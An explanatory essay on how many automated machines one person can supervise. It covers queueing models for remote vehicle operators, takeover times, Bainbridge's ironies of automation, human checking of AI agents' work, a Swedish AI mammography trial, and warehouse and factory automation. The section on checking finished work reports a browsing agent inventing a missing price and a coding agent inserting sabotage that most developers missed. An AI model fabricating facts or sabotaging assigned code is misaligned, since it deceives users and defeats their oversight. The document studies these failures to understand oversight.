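Supervising a machine can be worthwhile even if handling a referral takes a person as long as handling a whole case. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), a person who supervises a machine handles different problems than before, but no more of them. Supervision is worthwhile if the problems the machine can't solve are easier for the person than an average problem, as a smudged address on a parcel might be. In the older models, the referred problems can't be easier, because problems differ only in difficulty and the machine passes on the hardest.

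The basic formula also assumes that the machine's answers need no checking. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) adds the time an expert spends checking AI answers and correcting the wrong ones. Suppose the AI answers 90 percent of problems, each answer takes 0.1 units to check, and 5 percent of the answers are wrong and take another 0.5 units to correct. If the remaining 10 percent of problems still take 0.5 units each, the span falls from 20 to about 6. In the paper's model, adopting the AI makes the span of control drop suddenly, because firms then employ less knowledgeable workers, who rely on the AI for more problems that an expert must oversee.

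Some decisions may always need a person. In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), each worker takes up a minimum share of a manager's time that AI cannot reduce, as when a newspaper editor decides whether to run a contested story. If that minimum is 2 percent, a manager can supervise at most 50 workers. In the simple model, a span of 50 already saves 98 percent of the labour, so removing the limit could save at most another 2 percent.

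### Queues

The span formula uses averages. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg note that problems arriving at random could cause congestion, but they set this aside. With random arrivals, a supervisor whose average workload exactly fills the day will fall further and further behind, because they cannot save idle time from a quiet hour for a busy one.

Call centres face the same problem and commonly size their staff with a formula called Erlang C, after the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang, who studied telephone exchanges. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each request help once an hour on average, and each request takes 30 seconds to resolve. That makes 30,000 seconds of help per hour, enough to keep 8.3 operators continuously busy. For a load a and k operators, first calculate

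B = (a^k ÷ k!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^k/k!).

The share of requests that have to wait is then

C = B ÷ (1 − (a/k)(1 − B)).

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, and that every vehicle waits its turn. k must also be greater than a, or the queue never stabilizes.

| Fleet | Load, in operators | Operators on duty | Requests that wait | Vehicles per operator |
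|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 vehicles | 0.17 | 1 | 17% | 20 |
| 20 vehicles | 0.17 | 2 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 vehicles | 8.3 | 9 | 76% | 111 |
| 1,000 vehicles | 8.3 | 14 | 5% | 71 |
| 1,000 vehicles, five times the requests | 42 | 54 | 4% | 19 |

Nine operators could do all the work for 1,000 vehicles, but three-quarters of requests would wait, for an average of 45 seconds. With 14 operators, only about 5 percent of requests wait, for an average of about five seconds, and the operators are busy 60 percent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people's performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time, so the spare capacity also helps keep performance from falling.

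Small fleets do much worse. Twenty vehicles need two operators for a similar standard, a ratio of 10 to 1, and each operator is busy only 8 percent of the time. Fifty such fleets would need 100 operators between them if each ran its own centre, against 14 if they shared one. (Filling 14 seats day and night takes about 60 employees on 40-hour weeks.)

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) found the same economy of scale in staffing estimates for whole American cities. Los Angeles has about 2.1 times as much driving as Minneapolis but would need only about 1.8 times as many remote operators at the peak hour.

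These calculations are only as accurate as the request rate they use. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites Goodall's estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. Goodall assumed that a car needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged from self-driving in California in 2018. Daw and colleagues also based their estimates on disengagement reports, including a rate of one disengagement per 5,205 miles for Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company.

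Cruise's later robotaxi service in San Francisco triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles, according to press reporting cited in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024). That is at least 1,000 times the disengagement rate. The two figures count different events, and disengagement reports seem to leave out most of the routine questions that a driverless car sends to a remote operator. Using the disengagement rate to estimate operators' workload would therefore introduce an error that matters far more than the choice of queueing formula.

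The ratio also falls sharply if the remote person has to drive. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulates trucks with remote drivers and no self-driving. About 0.6 drivers per truck were enough to complete every tour with almost no delay, which saved 40 percent of labour. With fewer drivers, losses rose steeply. The saving comes from drivers being able to switch to another truck between trips.

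### When help cannot wait

One-to-many supervision can fail because a case takes too long to understand, a person cannot respond quickly enough, many machines need help at the same time, or a machine does not detect that it needs help. The time needed to understand a case is the easiest of these to add to the queueing example. If each request took ten minutes instead of 30 seconds, the 1,000 vehicles would keep 167 operators busy, so each operator could cover six vehicles at most.

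Speed is a different problem, which more staff can only partly solve. A car joining a motorway cannot wait in a queue for advice, so if every operator is busy, it has to merge without help. The quantity B in the queueing formula, known as Erlang B, is the share of requests that go unanswered in this way. With 14 operators for 1,000 vehicles, it is 2.2 percent. With 26, it is below one in a million, and there is still only one operator for every 38 vehicles. Covering requests that coincide at random therefore takes fairly few extra operators.

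Hickert and colleagues applied this approach to a simulation of one weekday's traffic at 1,097 merge points in three California counties. They assigned an operator to any automated car that could physically collide with another vehicle within the next five seconds. With a quarter of vehicles automated, Los Angeles County needed at most 32 operators at once and about eight on average. Giving each automated car its own supervisor would have taken 5,067 people at the peak. When the automated cars shared their plans and changed lanes to make room for one another, the peak fell to 25 operators.

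The simulation covers only merging and leaves out breaks and the time people need between tasks. It also assumes that someone who has just connected to a car can make the merge safer. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 150 metres in the five seconds allowed. How quickly people take over has to be measured in experiments, but if danger can develop in one second, somebody must already be watching that car. The supervision ratio is then close to one person per car, however many operators are on standby in the control room.

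### Safe waiting states

A machine avoids this problem if it can reach a safe waiting state, where it can pause without harm until a person responds. The simple robot that Olsen and Goodrich use as an example drives in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. A slow response only delays it. The same is true of an unfinished loan file, or of a taxi parked at the kerb with nobody in a hurry. In the example with 14 operators, the combined waiting time of all 1,000 vehicles is less than five minutes per hour.

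Other tasks have no such state, at least at the critical moment. An electricity grid has to match supply and demand continuously, and a machine that controls a patient's breathing cannot pause until a supervisor responds. An aircraft can circle, but only until its fuel runs low. Whether a car has such a state changes from moment to moment, since it can stop safely in a side street but not on a railway crossing or halfway through a merge.

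Engineers can sometimes gain time by having the machine request help earlier. Daw and colleagues describe a scheme in which a car reports its situation as it approaches something uncertain. Software simulates many ways the scene could develop, and remote workers choose a path for each before the car arrives. However, one request then becomes a large batch of tasks, all needed at once. Daw and colleagues calculate that even with batches of around 500 tasks, a fleet of 1,000 taxis needs no more operators than cars, though that ratio is much worse than 71 to 1.

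### Exceptions that arrive together

Both Erlang formulas assume that vehicles run into trouble independently of one another. In practice, many can need help at once, for example when a power cut knocks out every traffic light in a city or a faulty software update reaches the whole fleet overnight.

Suppose requests from the 1,000 vehicles suddenly rise fivefold, to 5,000 an hour. Answering them all would take about 42 operators, but the 14 on duty can answer only 1,680 an hour. At first the queue grows by about 55 cars a minute. In the Erlang C model it would grow without limit. In a real fleet it would level off, because a stopped car makes no new requests, but by then about two-thirds of the cars would be stuck.

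Handling the surge at the original standard would take 54 operators, 40 more than an ordinary day requires. Sharing operators between cities helps with a local storm, because the other cities are unaffected, but not with a software fault in every car. Safe waiting states also become less safe in a surge, because stopped taxis that would be only a nuisance individually may, in the hundreds, block ambulances and one another and cause further requests.

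Demand for operators peaks even on ordinary days. In the simulation by Hickert and colleagues, with a quarter of vehicles automated and no communication between cars, each county's peak demand was three to four times its daily average. A company can schedule more operators for rush hour, but it would find it harder to do so for a power cut.

### Machines that do not detect the problem

All these staffing calculations cover only the problems that vehicles detect and report. If the 1,000 vehicles detect 99 percent of their 1,000 problems an hour, ten an hour go unreported, and hiring more people to answer requests would not change that. A safe waiting state doesn't help either, because a car won't stop for a problem it hasn't detected.

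Olsen and Goodrich give a mild example, in which a robot keeps getting closer to its target while heading into a dead end. In their experiments, operators often noticed such problems before the robot did. But operators can do this only by watching robots that seem to be working properly, which takes the attention that neglect time was supposed to save.

A more cautious machine would miss fewer problems. Suppose engineers make the cars request help at the slightest doubt, so that they send five requests for every real problem. That would keep 42 operators busy, as in the surge, but the company can plan for it, and a staff of 54 still means about 19 cars per operator. A company can therefore handle many false alarms if the requests are short. If each one took ten minutes to understand, they would keep 833 operators busy, nearly one per car.

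False alarms can also hide real ones. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a security system that shows a guard whichever camera has detected the most movement. In a windstorm, the guard would mostly see waving trees. And extra caution works only if the software detects some uncertainty, so it does not fix the overconfidence that Koopman describes.

Hickert and colleagues call an operator whenever speeds and distances make a collision possible, rather than relying on the car's estimate of its own uncertainty. This works for merging because simple physics is enough to predict the dangerous moments. Such a rule is much harder to write for Koopman's example of a construction worker holding a stop sign, where the danger is that the car misinterprets what the worker is doing.

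## Experiments on people who supervise automation

The staffing formulas assume that a supervisor who turns to a machine in trouble can fix the problem. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave several reasons to doubt this. She was writing about industrial plants where operators who had once run the process by hand now oversaw computers that ran it.

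### What the designer leaves to the operator

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. Bainbridge pointed out that these tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and that the designer may have given little thought to how a person will manage them. The operator is left mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

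Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Someone who has only watched the controls for a long time may have become inexperienced again. They also take over when something is wrong with the plant and the job calls for more skill than usual.

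Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The mortgage clerk also needs time to pick up the context when opening a file, but a plant operator may not have half an hour, and one who has to act at once does so with very little information.

A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet expects the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job properly. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct. In a 1980 study by Ephrath that Bainbridge cites, performance was worse with a computer's help because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

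Bainbridge's remedies depended on how fast a process can go wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. If the process can be left for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. If it can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. To keep their skills, operators could run the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

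### Rare signals

"Ironies of Automation" is mostly argument, but its claim about attention is based on experiments. In the best known, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step round a blank dial and report the occasional double step. Citing Mackworth's 1950 report, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm is therefore needed, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

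The half-hour limit applies to someone watching a quiet display. In laboratory studies, Jeremy Wolfe and other psychologists have found a related problem in people who search one image after another. These searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, apparently because they become more willing to decide that nothing is there. Targets are rare in many real inspection jobs. In breast screening, radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

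Both effects mean that worse supervision may cancel part of any improvement in a machine. Suppose a machine makes an error in one case in 10 and its supervisor catches 90 percent of the errors, so that 1 percent of cases go out wrong. If engineers make the machine ten times as reliable and the supervisor, now seeing far fewer errors, catches only 60 percent of them, 0.4 percent of cases go out wrong, which is an improvement of only two and a half times.

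### Taking over a moving car

Hickert and colleagues assigned a remote operator to any car that could be in a collision within five seconds. Driving experiments give some idea of what a person can do in five seconds, although the drivers in these experiments are already in the car.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself until a warning sounds or a hazard appears, and the researchers time how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average time was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 and a range of 0.69 to 19.79. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so most had no reason to hurry.

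Comparisons within the same study give a better idea of what makes people slower or faster.

| Change in the experiment | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Driver holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Driver doing a visual task with hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
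| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Warning by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

Some of these comparisons, including the one for closed eyes, rest on five studies or fewer. Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average when they had little time and 3.95 seconds when nothing was urgent, which suggests that the averages partly reflect how quickly drivers thought they needed to act.

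The average is also a poor guide to safety, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures differences between experiments, not between drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that individual times are typically skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than average. If the times in some situation followed a log-normal curve, which has this skewed shape, with an average of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation between drivers of 1 second, about 3 percent of drivers would still not have responded after five seconds. Zhang and colleagues add that the published averages leave out participants who never responded.

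A driver who has just touched the brake may not yet have the car under control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measures reaction time and the time needed to regain control separately, in an experiment with 540 takeovers. Participants took an average of 3.1 seconds to react and, after pressing the takeover button, another 3.9 seconds to regain control. One participant needed more than 21 seconds for the second stage. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 210 metres in the average total of seven seconds.

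Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers take over from the automation better when the warning gives them somewhat more time than they need, but worse when it comes far too early, partly because they may treat it as a false alarm.

Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, which took an average of 1.14 seconds, much less than in the simulators. If many of these drivers were professional testers who were watching the road, ordinary owners would probably be slower. But *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. A driver can't rely on such a late warning and has to watch the road all the time, which people do badly when little happens.

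### Checking finished work

Someone checking an AI system's finished work has no deadline measured in seconds. Recent experiments suggest that people still miss many errors.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft program that browses the web to carry out a task and shows a log of its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

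In the first experiment, participants ran three tasks at once. Ordering a pizza went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and collecting a website's tuna recipes went wrong in five of ten. Working out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes went wrong in ten of twelve. In six of those attempts, the program could not find the price for a child and made one up. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

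The second study compared three ways of summarising the log. Participants recognised wrong answers 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the program's steps and 65 percent of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the program's assumptions. Each format came with different questions, so the comparison is loose. Several participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible plan without revealing that the program misread a page halfway through.

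In the third study, 12 new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the original display for four and an improved one for the rest. The improved display, which linked each requirement to the evidence for it, cut the average check from 233 to 221 seconds and raised the share of correct judgements from 73 to 77 percent. The detailed results imply that the whole gain in accuracy came from participants no longer rejecting right answers. With each display, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers. Their average confidence in those mistaken judgements rose from 3.6 with the original display to 4.8 with the improved one, on a seven-point scale, though the size of the increase is very uncertain with so few cases.

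Nearly four minutes is a long time to spend on a check that catches about half of the errors. Many participants used the browser to redo the task themselves, so the program saved them little or nothing.

Software developers seem to have similar trouble. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, a program that writes and tests software with little supervision. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger experiment with over 100 developers, in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitoring program gave explicit warnings, 56 percent still accepted the malicious code. Deliberate sabotage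 may come with a plausible cover story, so these figures probably overstate how often developers miss ordinary mistakes. But the experimenters attributed two-thirds of the failures to developers barely reviewing the code, which would let ordinary mistakes through too.

A system's accuracy doesn't determine how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

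### Supervising several machines at once

Nobody can read everything that several agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, while an adult reads ordinary prose at about 5.3. A person reading without a break would keep up with between a ninth and a sixth of one agent's output. Anyone supervising several such agents therefore has to rely on summaries and trust whatever they skip.

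Long and colleagues tested tools designed to make it easier to supervise several coding agents at once. Sixteen developers worked on two small software projects, with six requested changes and up to 20 minutes for each project. They used ordinary coding assistants for one project. For the other, they also had a planning screen, a record of each agent's work and a dashboard showing which agents were waiting for them. With the added tools, developers finished 5.7 of the six changes on average, compared with 4.2 without them, and completed 63 percent more changes per minute. The largest number of agents they ran at once rose from an average of 2.3 to 3.3. They also reported that keeping track of the agents and switching between them took less effort.

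They did not, however, report significantly more control over the agents or more success in redirecting them. The experiment also left out code review. If each change needed a four-minute check, about as long as the checks of web tasks took, then with the added tools the checking would take longer than the work, and the gain of 63 percent would shrink to about 23 percent. This calculation is rough because reviewing code is a different job, but it shows how quickly review can become the bottleneck.

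People supervising drones or coding agents can fail to notice when one needs attention. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, most of the time that drones spent waiting for attention was due to problems the operator had not noticed. Before the experiment, 11 of the 16 developers said they had missed changes in an agent's status in their own work, and 14 found switching between sessions mentally taxing.

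These experiments give little idea of how many machines one person can supervise. Cummings and Mitchell gave every participant four drones, and Long and colleagues let developers choose how many agents to run. To find out how errors grow with the number of machines, researchers would have to give comparable people different numbers of machines and count what they missed.

### What a laboratory session leaves out

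Failures have to be frequent in laboratory experiments because rare ones would take too long to observe. If an AI system made one mistake in 1,000 tasks and each check took four minutes, a participant would work for about 67 hours per mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made half of the answers wrong in their third study. Someone who finds an error every few minutes has good reason to keep looking, so people probably catch a smaller share of errors in everyday use. Several participants said they would check less thoroughly outside the study.

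Short sessions have the same bias. In Long and colleagues' experiment, developers had at most 20 minutes for the coding tasks in each project, less than the half hour after which Bainbridge expected attention to fail. The loss of skill she described would take far longer to appear, so an experiment of an hour or so can't test it. Her argument about skill remains less well supported than her argument about attention.

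Other features of the laboratory may make people perform worse than they would in real use. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, so drivers may respond less urgently. Participants are often new to the equipment, and drivers responded a second faster after a single takeover. Of the 16 developers, 15 called themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at running several agents. Practice should make inexperienced people faster, but it may also make them complacent.

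### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The strongest favourable result comes from a trial that avoided most of these problems by taking place in a working health service. In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). To test whether AI could reduce this work, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*).

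The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent. The radiologists also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, without a significant rise in false positives. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found a smaller difference, 6.1 against 5.1 per 1,000, that fell just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate in that analysis was 1.5 percent in both groups.

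A screening method can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so Gommers and colleagues also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that did not find them and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This narrowly rules out an increase of 20 percent or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance. AI support is more likely to reduce interval cancers than to increase them, but the result does not establish a reduction.

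Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups. Some of the gain in sensitivity may come from finding cancers that would never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks this is not the main explanation, since most of the additional cancers were small but invasive.

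Sorting scans is a very different job from watching a process. A mammogram does not change while it waits, so nobody has to take over within seconds. The radiologist examines a complete image rather than taking over a half-finished task, so there is little to catch up on. Radiologists also still read scans every day, so they keep much of the practice that Bainbridge's operators lost. If the software gives a dangerous scan a low score, a person still reads it.

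Sorting also changes how rare cancer is in each pile. If the work is counted in readings, a 44 percent reduction means an average of 1.12 readings per scan instead of two, so about 12 percent of scans had a second reader. In a Norwegian study of the same version of the software, 87 percent of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If the same was true in Sweden, radiologists found a cancer in about one in 22 scans in the high-risk pile, which had two readers, and in one in 1,100 of the rest. The single reader of the other pile is looking for something even rarer than before and may miss more of the cancers there, which is one reason the interval-cancer result matters.

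The trial's design could save at most half of the readings, because someone still looked at every scan. A clinic that already uses one reader per scan would have no second reading to remove. To save more than half, a screening programme would have to leave the low-scoring scans unread. If the Norwegian proportions held, it would miss about 0.8 of the 6.4 cancers per 1,000 that the Swedish radiologists found. It would still find about 5.6, more than the 5.0 found by standard double reading, with less than an eighth of the usual readings. This estimate combines data from two countries, and the approach would need its own trial. A health service might also reasonably refuse to leave scans unread when a radiologist would have found cancer in some of them.

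## Records of attempts to make the environment predictable

People often miss rare failures, so engineers have good reason to get rid of the exceptions instead. In his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, described two ways to make a machine work in a complex and changing world. Engineers can build a machine that responds flexibly, or they can "simplify and stabilize the environment" so that the machine doesn't need to (quoted in Langlois, 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*).

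Langlois illustrates the choice with travel across North America. The early explorers walked and climbed, which people can do on almost any ground. Once enough people were moving west, railway companies laid track. A locomotive is fast and carries a lot, but only where someone has already removed nearly all the variation in the ground.

David Autor's *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) draws a similar distinction, starting from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. Programmers can't write rules for a task that nobody can explain. Autor describes two ways around this problem. One is machine learning, in which a computer infers what to do from examples. The other is what he calls "environmental control", in which engineers change the surroundings until the task no longer requires the unexplained skill.

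Autor's clearest example of environmental control is windscreen installation. Robots install windscreens on assembly lines, where every car is new and arrives in the same position. In 2014, repair companies sent technicians, because removing a broken windscreen and preparing an old frame required more adaptability than any robot had. He adds that ordinary cars also depend on environmental control, since they need smooth, hard surfaces. These surfaces, mostly roads and car parks, cover about 43,000 square miles of the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii, roughly the area of Ohio.

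### What engineers change

A company can make an environment more predictable by shutting out people and weather, as a factory does with its walls. It can standardise the inputs, so that parts come in one size or applicants answer the same questions. It can add markers and sensors that show the machine where things are, such as position transmitters on every vehicle in a mine. Or it can leave the environment unchanged and serve only the part that is already regular. A system's operating domain is the set of places, conditions and inputs it is designed to handle. A robotaxi company that starts in a dry city with wide streets has chosen an easy domain. Restricting the domain requires no construction, but the company gives up every customer outside it.

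Standardising works best when engineers can list the possibilities in advance. Langlois distinguishes variation within a known set from other variation, and argues that computers have made the known kind cheap to handle. Dell's production system could build a computer from many combinations of processor, memory and drive, but customers could choose only from the parts on the menu. A mortgage application can likewise have a box for alimony but not for every odd circumstance, and the long tail consists largely of circumstances that nobody thought to list.

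Even on a well-controlled site, somebody has to deal with the remaining variation. Langlois describes the people around an assembly line, from maintenance crews and inspectors to managers, as "buffers" who absorb irregularities before they reach the machines. This saves labour because one person's preparation serves many cases. A worker who adjusts a machine in the morning may prevent the same fault in a thousand parts that day, whereas the mortgage clerk has to learn each file separately.

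### Sites with a single owner

Factories have the longest record of such attempts. Langlois traces pin output per worker over two centuries. In Adam Smith's day, ten men dividing the work made about 48,000 pins a day, or nearly 5,000 each. By Karl Marx's time, one machine made 145,000 a day, and one woman or girl looked after four machines, which together made almost 600,000. By 1980, one person could supervise 24 machines that each made 500 pins a minute, or about 6 million a day in total.

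Most of the last tenfold gain in output per worker came from each person supervising more machines. A machine of 1980 made about 240,000 pins in an eight-hour day, only 1.7 times as many as its Victorian predecessor, but each person looked after six times as many machines. Presumably the newer machines, working on uniform wire, needed help less often. Tailoring the environment therefore also helps one person oversee many tasks, because fewer exceptions mean fewer interruptions.

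A warehouse owner can design the whole building around the robots. Autor describes the system built by Kiva, a start-up that Amazon bought in 2012 for $775 million. Low, motorised robots drive underneath uniform racks of shelves, lift them and carry them across a level floor to workers. One group of workers puts incoming goods in places chosen by software, and another picks the items marked by a laser pointer. Only people handle the merchandise, a job for which Autor saw no viable robot at the time. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot.

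This is partial automation, but it avoids the problems that make partial automation disappointing elsewhere. Robots carry the shelves and people handle the goods, so everyone knows in advance which work remains. The picker doesn't have to watch the robots or learn where a rack has been, and the rack can wait if the picker is busy.

Metro operators usually control the tunnels, signals and trains, so passengers are the main source of surprises. On many driverless lines, doors along the platform edge keep people and their belongings off the track. Tokyo's Yurikamome line opened in 1995, Line 14 of the Paris Métro in 1998 and the Copenhagen metro in 2002, all designed to run trains with no staff on board. Operators can also convert old lines, as Paris did with Line 1 by 2012 and Line 4 by 2022.

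Driverless trucks work well in some mines, even though mines are outdoors and their roads move as the digging advances. The mining company decides who may enter the pit and can require a position transmitter on every vehicle that does. It also does the digging, so it knows about each change to the roads before the trucks meet it. Rio Tinto reported that in 2017 each driverless truck at its iron ore mines in Western Australia worked about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15 percent less per unit. These are the company's own figures, and it may have begun with the pits that suited the trucks best.

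### Too few orders for the robots

A company has to spend money on a controlled site before the site can save any. In 2018 the American supermarket chain Kroger formed a partnership with Ocado, a British company whose robots help assemble online grocery orders in large warehouses. In November 2025 Kroger announced that it would close the sites in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida and take a charge of about $2.6 billion, according to Mistry in *Kroger to close three automated delivery fulfillment sites, incur $2.6 billion charge*. Five others, in Ohio, Texas, Georgia, Colorado and Michigan, stayed open (Retail Customer Experience, 2025).

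Whether a robotic warehouse saves money depends on how many orders it handles. Suppose one costs $400,000 a week regardless of volume, and saves $8 per order compared with having staff collect the goods in an ordinary shop. It breaks even at 50,000 orders a week. At 30,000 orders it saves only $240,000, so it loses $160,000 a week even if the robots never make a mistake. Li and colleagues found the same dependence on scale in computer vision, where few firms had enough work to recover the cost of their own system.

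Kroger's explanation fits this. It said that the automated network had not met financial expectations, according to Retail Systems' *Ocado shares drop as Kroger announces closure of automated warehouses*, and that it would keep using automated sites where demand was denser. Grocery Dive reported that Kroger had paused the project in September 2023 to see whether the existing sites would meet their targets, and that it also decided to close three smaller sites that worked with the robotic warehouses. Ocado expected more than $250 million in compensation for the closures, according to RetailWire's *Has Kroger discovered the limits of automated warehouses*.

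Two months later, the owner of the Canadian chain Sobeys decided to close its Ocado warehouse in Calgary. ZDNet Korea's *오카도, 북미서 연속 악재…캐나다 물류센터도 문 닫는다*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alberta's online grocery market was smaller and growing more slowly than the company had expected. It adds that these warehouses must run close to full capacity to make a profit and work best in dense cities such as London.

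Kroger's online sales had grown by double-digit percentages for five quarters in a row, according to *Why Kroger Is Closing Three of Its Ocado Automated Fulfillment Centers* on the trade blog WarehouseAutomation.ca, so a general lack of interest in online groceries doesn't explain the closures well. Customers may have wanted a different service. In its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Kroger told investors that customers increasingly valued speed, flexibility and convenience, and that it was using its shops more to fill orders. A shop is usually closer to the customer than a regional warehouse, and Kroger said it could deliver in as little as 30 minutes.

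Population density may not be enough either. WarehouseAutomation.ca's *Why GIANT Is Shutting Down Its AutoStore E-Commerce Hub* describes the closure of another grocer's automated warehouse in Philadelphia, which was meant to serve the densely populated city. When it opened in 2021, nearly 70 robots and more than 120 workers were meant to handle up to 15,000 orders a week. Even at full capacity, that is at most 125 orders per worker per week, so the grocer still had to pay for a lot of labour.

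The grocery closures are weak evidence about how well the robots worked. Kroger gave financial reasons for them, though unreliable robots could also have raised its costs. A facility can be predictable enough for robots and still have too few customers to cover its costs.

### Variation inside the factory

Tesla owned its California car factory, designed the car and decided how to build it, so it had about as much control over production as a company can have. It planned to make 5,000 of its new Model 3 cars a week in 2018. IMD's *Tesla's problem*, a commentary by two professors, noted that Tesla had not reached even half that number, and quoted Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that "excessive automation was a mistake".

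The professors argue that small physical discrepancies build up in a highly automated plant. A wheel breaks, the floor wears down or someone positions a part imprecisely, and eventually a component isn't where the next robot needs it. Langlois makes the related point that the faster any assembly line runs, the more damage leftover variation does.

A rough calculation shows that even a little variation can stop an automated line for much of the week. Suppose a line has 500 automated steps, and each step jams on one car in 10,000. At 5,000 cars a week, the line jams about 250 times. If each jam stops the whole line for 20 minutes, the factory loses 83 hours, about half the week. A person doing the same step could often straighten the part and carry on. Engineers can reduce the loss by keeping a stock of half-finished cars between steps, but that takes up space and costs money.

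Weak demand can't explain the shortfall, because Tesla had a long waiting list for the car. Inexperience is a more serious rival explanation, since new car lines usually start slowly and Tesla had never made a car in such numbers. The professors rely on Musk's diagnosis and general reasoning, not on records from the plant, so they can't tell whether the cause was too much automation or the usual difficulties of starting a new line. Tesla did reach 5,000 cars in the last week of June 2018, partly by adding an assembly line in a tent that relied more on manual work. That fits Musk's diagnosis, but adding any assembly line would have raised output.

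### Why most trains still have drivers

Nearly all mainline trains have drivers, even in rich countries such as Switzerland, Japan and France, although fixed tracks and timetables make the trains seem almost as easy to automate as metros. An obvious reason is that mainline railways share their space. Roads cross the track, people and animals wander onto it, and trains from several companies may use the same line. Fencing thousands of kilometres of track costs far more than putting doors on a few dozen metro platforms, and a track owner can't rely on new signalling equipment until every company has fitted it to its trains.

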